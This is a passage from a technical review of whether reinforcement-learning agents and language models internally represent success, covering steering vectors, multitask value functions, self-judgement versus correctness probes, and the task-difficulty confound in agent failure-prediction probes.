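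The top-right vector is the difference between the network's activations on a maze edited to have an open path to the extreme top-right corner and its activations on the original maze. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the corner, and a vector computed in one maze often worked in others. Subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the top right and that the vector raises it. The vector may transfer simply because the corner is in much the same part of the picture in every large maze, while the cheese moves. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

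Neither vector represents success in this report's sense. The cheese channels mark where the cheese is, and they should do so equally well whether the agent is one step away or lost deep in a dead end. Value would differ greatly between those situations because it also depends on the agent's position and the walls. The top-right vector comes closer, since a priority measures how strongly an option attracts the agent, but an agent can be strongly attracted to a corner it has no chance of reaching. By contrast, the vectors in the language-model maze described earlier compare walks that ended well with walks that ended badly. Mini and colleagues studied what the agent heads for, and their experiments leave open whether its network also represents how well the agent is doing.

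### Subgoals in Craftax

A later experiment tested whether a more complex agent could be redirected in a similar way. It used Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to complete a series of achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained with PPO for a billion steps.

Linear probes could predict from the agent's hidden states which subgoal it seemed to be pursuing. Probes trained on the raw observations did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the sensible next step obvious. Steering along the probe directions did not make the agent pursue other subgoals. The agent therefore probably has no hidden-state variable for its current goal that an experimenter can simply overwrite, or at least none that these probes could find.

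Changing the weights worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on different rewards, such as one for killing cows, and copied the most important weights into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, were enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one on its new task. The important weights seemed to be tied to particular goals, and no common set could direct the agent towards any given goal. This fits a network with many separate learned behaviours better than one with a general goal-seeking mechanism that only needs a target. However, the weights that change during fine-tuning show where a new behaviour is easy to add, which may not be where the old goals were stored.

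Subgoals may be easier to find in networks that learn by prediction. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a six-layer transformer that learned to predict recorded behaviour in a gridworld. Linear probes on its deep layers could identify the subgoal behind the behaviour, although the recordings contained no subgoal labels.

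### One network, many games

An agent that plays many games could represent success with one signal shared across games or with a separate signal for each. Early multi-game agents needed special treatment of value because scores differ enormously between games, and a game with large scores can dominate training.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one network on 57 Atari games. All the games share its main body, or trunk, but the critic has a separate output for each. The value of state s in game i is

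v_i(s) = σ_i · n_i(s) + μ_i

where μ_i and σ_i are a running average and standard deviation of the returns in game i, and n_i(s) is a normalised estimate that the network computes as a weighted sum of the trunk's last hidden state. If returns average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 500 in one game, and 10 with a standard deviation of 4 in another, then 1,500 in one and 14 in the other both become +1. The method raised the agent's median score from 59.7% of a human's to 110.7%. With the games' original scores, which earlier agents had usually clipped to a small range, it made the difference between 0.3% and 107.0%.

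After this scaling, the value estimate in every game measures how much better than usual the agent is doing. Each game has its own weights for reading that estimate from the trunk. The 57 sets of weights could all point in the same direction or each in a different one, and the agent could score well either way. Training uses the estimates only to compute updates, and the actor does not receive them as input.

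In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) use one return scale for all games and choose actions based on the predicted return. They trained a transformer on recordings of other agents playing 41 Atari games at every stage of learning. At each step, it predicts the return still to come, as a whole number from −20 to 100, and then predicts an action to go with that return. Because the recordings include bad play, the researchers favor high returns when the agent plays by multiplying the probability of each return R by exp(10 × (R + 20)/120). For example, suppose the model gives a return of 10 a probability of 0.6 and a return of 40 a probability of 0.1. The multiplier for 40 is e^2.5, or about 12, times the multiplier for 10, so 40 becomes about twice as likely as 10. The agent scored 126% of human level across the 41 games.

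Part of the shared representation here comes from the design, because one output layer predicts returns for all games. The last hidden state therefore has to represent "40 points to come" the same way in every game. But the same return can reflect different levels of success in different games. A return of 20 is nearly the best possible result in Pong, where a match ends at 21, but could be a poor one in a shooting game.

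### Goal satisfaction in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes an early test of whether one agent represents success across thousands of tasks. DeepMind researchers trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with ramps, floors and movable objects. Each task's goal has one or more options, such as "black pyramid near yellow sphere, or black pyramid on orange floor", and the agent earns reward by satisfying any one of them.

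The network estimates a separate value for the whole goal and for each option. The value of the whole goal should be at least as high as that of the best option. Training encourages this, and it held about 90% of the time. In one episode, the agent was about to carry the pyramid to the orange floor when the yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for the sphere option jumped, the estimate for the whole goal followed, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

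The researchers recorded 30,000 episodes and fitted a Kohonen network, which sorts hidden states into a two-dimensional map of clusters without using labels. They then tested whether a state's cluster could be used to predict a given property. They counted a property as present in the hidden states if the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on states with the property and on states without it, reached 80%. The property "the agent is in a rewarding state" met this threshold. The actor does not receive the reward as an input, so the network must have computed this from the agent's observations and goal. A single cluster identified rewarding states with a balanced accuracy of more than 75% across the test tasks. This is some of the best evidence that an agent trained without human text can have one success signal for many tasks.

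However, much of that signal came from the design. An extra training objective taught the network to predict whether each relation in its goal currently held. Those predictions fed into a single value function used for every option and goal, so the network only had to combine a few true-or-false answers to detect success. The tasks also share one world and one language for goals, which makes them far more alike than Pong and a maze, let alone algebra and web shopping.

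The hidden states also did not reveal the status of relations that belonged only to options the agent was not pursuing. An agent that satisfied one of those options by accident might therefore not register that it had done so.

### Newer tests

Recent multitask agents cover more tasks with a single critic. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) used large critics that receive a learned vector identifying the task, and tested them on more than 280 tasks. The critics learned new tasks efficiently, but shared representations of movement and physics could explain this as well as a shared representation of success.

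Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on 200 tasks, including locomotion, manipulation and arcade games. An encoder shared by all tasks feeds both the actor and the critic. The researchers plotted the encoder's hidden states for two smaller sets of tasks along the two directions of greatest variation, and found a separate cluster for each task. Azizian and colleagues suspected the same arrangement in language models. Covering 95% of the variation took 66 directions in one set and 89 in the other, so the plots can't rule out a shared value direction among those left out.

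The agent also transferred to 28 new tasks. Before any further training, its average normalised score on them was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a rival multitask agent. After 200,000 more steps, the scores were 0.62 and 0.55. Both initial scores are low, so neither agent could do much on an unfamiliar task without training on it.

An agent's success signal can only be as accurate as its knowledge of its situation. Allchin (2026) tested that knowledge in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using small recurrent networks trained from scratch on hidden state machines. In the simplest task, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the final number of 1s is even. It sees every symbol but has to keep track of the count itself.

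With one symbol left, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing it, in which case it can always win. Otherwise it wins half the time. The value is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whether the count so far is odd or even, and the same calculation gives 0.75 at every earlier step. A critic could thus predict the value exactly until the last symbol even if the network did not track whether the count was odd or even. This may be part of why the task is hard to learn from reward.

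A weak actor-critic algorithm did no better than random play on this task, and a probe for the hidden state stayed at chance. PPO reached about 80% of the best possible success rate, and the probe improved modestly. The probe failed on 86 of 103 new tasks of the same general type, in which no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. Most of these failures came with low reward. In rare cases, an agent earned high reward without encoding the hidden state, and such an agent could be unable to represent whether the goal condition held.

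Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed π0.5, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, for the fraction of the task remaining. A single linear probe on the first layer of the language part accounted for 95% of the variance in progress and also worked on unseen tasks. When the researchers changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" but kept the image the same, the probe's output hardly changed. The probe apparently tracked how far along the scene looked, regardless of the instructed task.

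A layer 10 probe retrained with examples of mismatched instructions, all labelled as no progress, did respond to the change of instruction, but it accounted for only 33% of the variance in progress. It may also have learned only to detect that the instruction didn't fit the scene, rather than to estimate progress on the new task.

Steering also failed. When Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the first layer's hidden state toward "further along", the readings in later layers did not change and the robot's actions did not move toward those of a later stage. They steered only the first layer, where the probe had ignored the instruction, so the result provides little evidence about whether a goal-dependent progress signal deeper in the network affects the robot's actions.

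## The case that the shared signal is self-judgement

A probe on a language model can predict success on many tasks without measuring success itself, like the robot probe that did not use the instruction. If it measures something else, that is most likely the model's judgement of its own work, which is usually favourable when the work is right.

### Four kinds of answer

Lu separates objective correctness from self-judgement by sorting answers on both at once, which gives four kinds of answer.

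Suppose a network has given 100 answers, and its hidden state for each answer consists of two numbers. The verdict number is 2 if the network endorses the answer and −2 if it rejects it. The correctness number is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

| Answer | Count | Hidden state (verdict, correctness) | Score along (2.4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, endorsed | 40 | (2, 1) | 6.8 |
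| B: right, rejected | 10 | (−2, 1) | −2.8 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | 10 | (2, −1) | 2.8 |
| D: wrong, rejected | 40 | (−2, −1) | −6.8 |

The right answers average (1.2, 1) and the wrong ones (−1.2, −1), so the difference of means is (2.4, 2). Computing it doesn't require the model's verdicts. Along this direction, the right answer scores higher in 2,400 of the 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which is an AUROC of 0.96. The other 100 pairs all match a B with a C, and in each of them the wrong answer, which the model was confident in, scores higher than the right answer, which it doubted.

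A correctness signal and a self-judgement signal both rank A above D, so comparing those answers cannot tell the two signals apart. Comparing A with C is not decisive either, because the model may endorse a right answer more firmly than a wrong one. The two signals rank only B and C in opposite orders.

### Two directions

Let μ_A, μ_B, μ_C and μ_D be the average hidden states of the four kinds of answer. The self-judgement direction is endorsed minus rejected, computed separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged:

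W_self = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

The correctness direction is right minus wrong, computed separately for endorsed and rejected answers:

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

In the example, these are (4, 0) and (0, 2). Along (0, 2), every right answer scores 2 and every wrong one scores −2, so B always scores higher than C. If real networks stored correctness this cleanly, the method would find it.

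### Mathematics and film actors

Lu ran the test on Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, using 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 questions asking who played a given character in a given film. Calculating a number in several steps has little in common with recalling a name, so a direction that works for both is probably fairly general.

Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that the model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct. A pair stayed in the sample only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. The hidden state comes from the last token of the answer, before the model is asked whether the answer is correct. Because every question supplies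 one correct and one incorrect answer, a direction can't do well by detecting easy questions.

Each direction was then fitted on one subject and applied unchanged to the B and C answers in the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the middle-to-late layers. The self-judgement direction should rank endorsed answers higher, and the correctness direction should rank correct answers higher.

| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction |
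|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
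| OLMo 3 7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in all eight cases and the correctness direction in none. The low AUROCs also show that the direction built to isolate correctness measured the model's verdict instead. Among B and C answers, the right ones are exactly the ones the model rejected, so an AUROC of 0.300 for correctness is an AUROC of 0.700 for endorsement.

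The plain difference between right and wrong answers, which many studies use as a correctness direction, also ranked the confident error above the doubted truth in 57% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model and subject.

Even on new questions from its own subject, the correctness direction beat chance only for Llama on mathematics (AUROC 0.693). The other seven AUROCs ranged from 0.219 to 0.483.

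Lu also applied the directions to MMLU and to a two-option version of TruthfulQA, inserting each answer letter as if the model had chosen it. Across all 16 combinations of model, source subject and target, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness direction scored below 0.5 (0.206 to 0.487).

### Why the correctness direction falls below chance

A direction that carried no information in the new subject would score about 0.5, so something must push the score lower. One likely cause is that the model's verdicts vary in strength. If the model endorses right answers more firmly than wrong ones, subtracting μ_C from μ_A leaves some self-judgement in the correctness direction.

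Suppose that in the example being right adds 0.5 to the verdict number and being wrong subtracts 0.5. The correctness direction becomes (1, 2). It still works on its own task, where B scores 0.5 and C scores −0.5. On a subject where the network stores correctness in a third number and the second is always 0, only the verdict number affects the score. B then scores −1.5 and C scores 1.5, so the confident error always scores higher than the correct answer.

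As in the case for separate signals, there is a shared part and a private part. Here self-judgement is the shared part and correctness is the private one. For most of these models the private part must be small, because otherwise the correctness direction would have worked better on its own subject.

Some information about correctness still transfers between subjects, though the signal mostly follows the verdict. In another analysis, Lu used all four kinds of answer and compared answers to the same question. With the verdict held fixed, right answers scored about 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations higher than wrong ones on both transferred directions. The gap between endorsed and rejected answers was larger, at about 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations.

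### Controls

Several simpler explanations fail. The self-judgement direction stayed ahead in all eight transfers between mathematics and films after adjustment for the answer's length and the probability the model gave it. It also stayed ahead in all eight when the directions were fitted only on differences between two answers to the same question. Random directions and directions built from shuffled labels produced much smaller gaps.

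The self-judgement direction might also reflect a tendency to say "Yes". To check this on MMLU and TruthfulQA, Lu had the models reply X for correct and Y for incorrect, then the other way round, and averaged the two. The self-judgement direction stayed ahead in all 16 combinations, though four of these results are uncertain because they rest on only 4 or 13 answers of type B. For one combination, OLMo from films to TruthfulQA, the gap disappeared in a different control that adjusted for the answer letter and its probability.

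### What the conflict cases leave out

The sample is heavily selected. Qwen 2.5 7B contributed only 912 pairs from the 17,856 film records, and OLMo contributed 362 from the 5,549 mathematics problems. The sample leaves out questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, as well as its hesitant verdicts. Every test answer is a number, a name or a letter, which is very different from an agent working on a codebase for an hour. The study reads hidden states without altering them, so it can't show that the shared direction produces the verdict.

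A more basic difficulty is that B and C are, by definition, the cases in which the model's verdict is wrong. Suppose we look only at the days when a good weather forecaster was confidently wrong. Every dry day had a forecast of rain, so the forecasts do worse than chance, but they are still forecasts of the weather. Likewise, a model's best estimate of correctness would fail on B and C if its verdict came from that estimate.

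The results therefore count against a shared signal that tracks success more accurately than the model's verdict. They don't show whether the signal is a fallible estimate of success or just a bias toward the model's own answer. That difference matters because value in reinforcement learning is also an estimate, which a critic can get wrong.

### Estimate or commitment

Lu notes that the models' verdicts on their own answers may reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment as well as a check of the answer. The models also judged their answers very differently. On the mathematics pairs, Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed 75% of its wrong answers, while the 14B version rejected 55% of its right ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) bases its conclusion on a test in which models can abstain.

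*Room to Reconsider* (2026) studies models that are challenged on an answer and may change it. A probe trained to tell whether a model would keep or correct a wrong answer also predicted, when replies were cut short, whether it would keep or abandon a right one. The AUROC was 0.57 to 0.69 across layers in three models. The signal is weak, but we would expect it if part of the tendency to drop an answer is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

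However, verdicts do respond to evidence. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to check several answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of answers taken from unrelated questions. A model that endorsed everything would not show this pattern. The gap between 59% and 31% might reflect Gemma's bias toward its own answers, or Gemma might find its own mistakes more plausible than GPT-4o's.

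The same study's verdict probe read the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the model saw the request to check that answer. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the later verdict and 0.46 with actual correctness. The researchers then blanked out the answer in the prompt, and the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no ability. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in layer 30 alone, brought d′ back to 0.89.

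So the model has the information for its verdict before it is asked for one, and can use it. Removing only the line break's state did no harm, apparently because the last token of the answer holds the same information. But the intervention was done within one task at a time, so it doesn't show that one direction drives verdicts in both trivia and the sentence-pair task MNLI.

Hidden states at the line break also held information that the verdict lacked. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, these states predicted whether the replacement would be right, with an AUROC of 0.614 on trivia and 0.862 on MNLI, where the model's stated confidence was nearly useless. This is the signal that did not transfer between the two tasks.

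### The maze axis and the value axis

The value axis fits the self-judgement reading well, since its mathematics tests never used the answer key. The code test by Jiang and colleagues does use an external standard, but a model would presumably reject a program with shuffled lines, so both readings predict a low score. The word-preference result fits too, because a favourite word in a variable name could raise the model's opinion of a program without making it more correct.

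A self-judgement signal would produce roughly what Han and colleagues found in the maze study. The maze axis looks like a harder case because it scored right answers above wrong ones even among answers given with similar confidence, but stated confidence is a poor measure of the internal verdict. Among Gemma's wrong trivia answers, Kumaran and colleagues could predict the verdict with an AUROC of 0.958 from the hidden state but only 0.703 from stated confidence. Two answers in the same confidence bin can therefore differ a lot in self-judgement, and the right one will tend to have the higher score. The self-judgement direction in Lu's experiment also scored right answers above wrong ones when the verdict was the same.

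This is compatible with Han and colleagues' reading of the axis as an estimate of how the system is doing, because an estimate can be wrong. But it means the axis may be closer to a belief than to a feeling. Williams similarly points out that, for all such axes, existing experiments don't distinguish believing that a desire has been satisfied from being in a pleasant state.

The direct test would score B and C answers on both axes. If correct answers the model doubted scored above wrong answers it was confident in, the axis would hold information about success that is missing from the model's own verdict. If they scored below, an auditor using the axis would miss the same errors as the model.

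## Whether agent probes read the attempt or the task

An agent that crafts an item or fixes a bug works over many rounds and can go wrong in any of them, so a running estimate of success should be more useful to it than to a model that answers one question. Several groups have trained probes to predict, after a few rounds, whether an agent will fail. The probes score well, but it is unclear how much of each score comes from recognising hard tasks and how much from tracking how the attempt is going.

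### Stopping hopeless attempts early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such probes to save computation. They ran three small language models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B) in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes a target item by following multi-step recipes. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop and buys an item that matches a request. Each model made 800 attempts in each environment, eight at each of 100 crafting tasks and four at each of 200 shopping tasks.

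After each round, the researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action to predict whether the attempt would eventually fail. They tested each probe only on tasks it had not been trained on. In TextCraft, the AUROC after the first round was already 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.81 for Qwen3 1.7B. In WebShop the signal came later, with the AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B rising from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three.

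They then placed a gate after each of the first six rounds, which stops the attempt if the probe's score is above a threshold. They chose the thresholds together because the gates may stop some of the same attempts. If two gates each let through 98% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the pair lets through 98% when both stop the same attempts, but only 96% when they stop different ones. They searched 46,656 combinations of gate settings on one set of tasks and tested the best combination on others.

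Six gates saved 60.2% of generated tokens for Qwen 2.5 7B in TextCraft and 54.9% for Qwen3 1.7B in WebShop when the target was to let 90% of would-be successes run to the end. A single gate saved 40.1% and 8.3%, respectively. With a 95% target, six gates saved 45.0% and 41.5%.

A probe on the agent's hidden states did much better than a scorer that used only visible behaviour, such as the probability of the agent's actions, the amount of text and the number of error messages. With Qwen3 1.7B in WebShop and the 95% target, the probe saved 41.6% and the scorer saved 9.9%. But the hidden states also contain information about the task, and the scorer's features do not, so the comparison can't show whether the probe's advantage comes from the attempt or from the task.

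That result doesn't test for a shared representation either, because each environment had its own probes, fitted on its own attempts. The same is true of the results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where probes for the two Qwen models reached AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.764. Ruan and colleagues note that nobody has tested their probes in a new environment without refitting.

### Two Django tasks

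The most direct challenge to results of this kind came three months later. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Mohsen EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues begin with the success-failure pairs behind an AUROC. Some pairs come from a single task and others from two, and the AUROC splits accordingly:

A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which the same model made both attempts at the same task, A_within is the AUROC over those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC over the rest.

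Their example uses two bug reports from Django, a framework for building websites. An agent tried each one ten times and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor ignores the attempts and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. There are ten failures and ten successes, so there are 100 pairs of one failure and one success.

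| Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

Counting each tie as half, the predictor ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, for a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Eighteen pairs come from the same task, so w = 0.18, and all of them are ties, so A_within is 0.50. A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

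Same-task pairs count for less as the number of tasks grows. With N tasks, half easy and half hard, there are 5N failures and 5N successes, which form 25N² pairs. Only 9N of these pairs come from the same task, so their share is w = 0.36/N. At 500 tasks, w is about 0.0007, close to the 0.00068 found in real recordings of a coding agent on that many tasks. A pooled AUROC on a benchmark of this size therefore depends almost entirely on pairs from different tasks.

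### How far difficulty alone can go

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues applied the same idea to 80,036 attempts by three Llama 3 models at coding tasks. Their "difficulty oracle" scores each attempt by the failure rate of the model's other attempts at that task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945, at the top of the 0.85 to 0.94 range often reported for published failure predictors. For the within-task test, they gave all attempts at a task the same score, so the AUROC was 0.500 by construction.

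The oracle needs a record of earlier attempts, which a new task doesn't have. A predictor that used only the bug report's text and the software project's name did much worse, with a pooled AUROC of 0.598. But in a separate collection covering ten domains and 17 models, a predictor that used only the domain and the difficulty level assigned by the benchmark's creators reached 0.826. The released EarlyEval monitor reached 0.72 on another set of coding tasks before the agent had done anything.

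In the collection with 17 models, the model's record on the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and the full record of what the agent did in the current attempt gave 0.726. Together they gave 0.923, so the attempt added 0.029 to the AUROC from the task record alone.

### Hidden states and length

These predictors used what the agent did and wrote. A hidden state might contain information about the attempt that isn't visible in the agent's behaviour, so the researchers also tested probes. They used recordings from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), in which two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attempted each of 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified about ten times. The researchers fed the recorded tokens back through the models, took the hidden state after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10 at four layers, and trained linear probes to predict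 the outcome.

The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. One combination of turn and layer remained significant for Qwen after correction for multiple tests, with an AUROC of 0.551, but none did for Laguna. When the researchers gave the probe a feature that encoded the outcome, it scored 1.000, so the procedure can find a signal. The Laguna data were enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

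Probes on the same hidden states identified the software project with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and explained up to 98% of the variance in the attempt's length. A baseline that predicted failure from length alone, using the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns, beat the best probe on pooled AUROC by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. The baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, which is about chance. After one turn, the token position probably mostly reflects the length of the bug report, which is the same for every attempt at a task.

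Some studies test a monitor after a set fraction of an attempt, such as the first quarter. This can also leak information about the attempt's final length, because the cutoff can't be located until the attempt ends. When EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published monitor called Automata, its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the attempt. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

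### What a perfect estimate would score

The network could have an estimate of value even though the within-task AUROC is 0.51 after one turn. Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, and so with the same value. Even a perfect critic would therefore give every attempt the same score at the start, and its within-task AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The AUROC can rise only as the attempts diverge.

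A probe AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the network doesn't track the attempt, or that the attempts don't yet differ much in their chances of success. Suppose that after three turns half of the attempts have a 60% chance of success and the other half a 40% chance. Then 60% of the eventual successes come from the better half, and 60% of the failures come from the worse half. Among pairs of one success and one failure, a perfect critic ranks the success higher in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and gives a tie in 48%, so its AUROC is 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60. With chances of 90% and 10%, it would be 0.90.

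A second problem is that these probes learned from many tasks at once. Failures and successes across those tasks differ mostly in task difficulty, so a probe trained to separate them may miss a weaker signal that separates successful from failed attempts at the same task.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tests whether a probe on a reasoning model can tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. The data were 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result of 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed at chance at every point tested up to token 512. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32. Bulut attributes this drop to information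 about the question, which is still present in the hidden state just after the question and fades as the model writes.

Bulut then subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, so that a probe could no longer gain from telling problems apart. The within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at token 4 and 0.556 at token 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. When Bulut fitted a probe to each problem separately, most of the signal was in three of the 22 problems, where the AUROC at token 4 was 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. So the hidden states contain information about the attempt, but much of it seems to be about whether the model skipped its reasoning.

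The difficulty effect can be large. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had just one other attempt.

### Later rounds and weaker agents

If attempts at the same task diverge as they proceed, the signal should grow with time, and in one set of data it does. Among 63,657 of the Llama 3 attempts, all at least ten turns long, the within-task AUROC of a behaviour-based predictor rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Among 67,074 attempts by a much stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from turn 2 to turn 20.

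Weaker agents fail more predictably. Across the 17 models in the ten-domain collection, the correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Within the Llama 3 family, it was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model after ten turns and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Weak agents may fail more visibly, for example by repeating a command that has already failed. These figures come from behaviour, so they don't show that the hidden states of weak agents contain a success signal.

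The agents that Ruan and colleagues studied, which have 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, could still have an internal signal about the attempt itself. The best hint is that probe performance in WebShop rises from 0.59 to 0.90 over three rounds, although the task stays the same. The rise could also have other causes. Attempts that finish early drop out, which changes the mix, and by round three the agent has seen search results that may reveal how hard the request is to satisfy. The researchers recorded four or eight attempts at each task, so their data could show whether the probe reads the attempt or the task.

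Even a probe that reads the attempt may not be reading success. *PAIR* (2026) reports that in multi-turn agents, hidden-state probes track whether a step is consistent with earlier turns more than whether it is correct. If the agent makes a mistake in turn two and builds on it in turn three, such a probe gives turn three a high score. It gives a low score to a turn that repairs the mistake. Attention features did not have this problem, although they were less accurate when the earlier turns contained no mistakes. The bias resembles the self-judgement signal described in the previous section, and measuring AUROC within each task would not remove it.

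### Whether stopping early pays

Even if a probe only recognises hard tasks, it still saves tokens, but a simpler way to use the same information is to work on the easier tasks first. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues compared the two policies by replaying recorded attempts under a fixed token budget and counting the tasks solved. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 2 million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success per token solved 162 tasks. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53, and an ideal policy with access to every task's success rate solved 173.

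With Laguna, stopping attempts based on a monitor solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well. Adding the monitor to a good choice of tasks made no reliable difference. In simulations of monitors with different accuracy, stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55.

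This is consistent with the 60.2% token saving in TextCraft, which was measured on a fixed list of attempts. Ruan and colleagues did not measure what an agent could achieve with the tokens it saved.

### Moving a probe between environments

The strongest evidence for a general signal would be a probe that works in an environment it was not trained on. Among studies of language-model agents, Silva and colleagues come closest to showing this. Their probes read the hidden state throughout an attempt and predict whether the current program passes its tests. They trained probes on SWE-bench Verified, applied them without refitting to SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks in several programming languages, and did the same in reverse. The AUROCs for full correctness and for partial correctness (fewer failing tests than at the start) were 0.71 to 0.84 on the benchmark used for training and 0.63 to 0.78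 on the other.

Both benchmarks consist of software repositories that need fixing, and the agent uses the same tools in both, so moving a probe from one to the other is a small change of environment. The AUROCs also pool different tasks. The stage of the work is a further confound, because each task starts with failing tests and the program is always incorrect before the first successful edit. A probe that detected whether the agent had started editing would therefore do better than chance in both benchmarks. The researchers also trained probes to predict correctness many steps ahead. The AUROC fell as the prediction distance grew to about 25 steps, then stayed at about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro up to 50 steps ahead. A signal of task difficulty would produce such a plateau, since difficulty doesn't change as the agent works.

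*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) probes for success and failure in two quite different environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. The probes were less accurate in ALFWorld. The paper treats the environments as separate case studies, with a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for each. Because fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, comparing the probes would not show what a single agent does in both environments.

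### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Robotics has gone further, because developers want one failure detector for every task. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the last hidden states of a robot policy. The network learns from successes and failures on some tasks, then scores attempts at tasks it wasn't trained on. Averaged over four simulated settings, the simpler of its two versions had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers conclude that the policies' knowledge of success and failure is generic across tasks.

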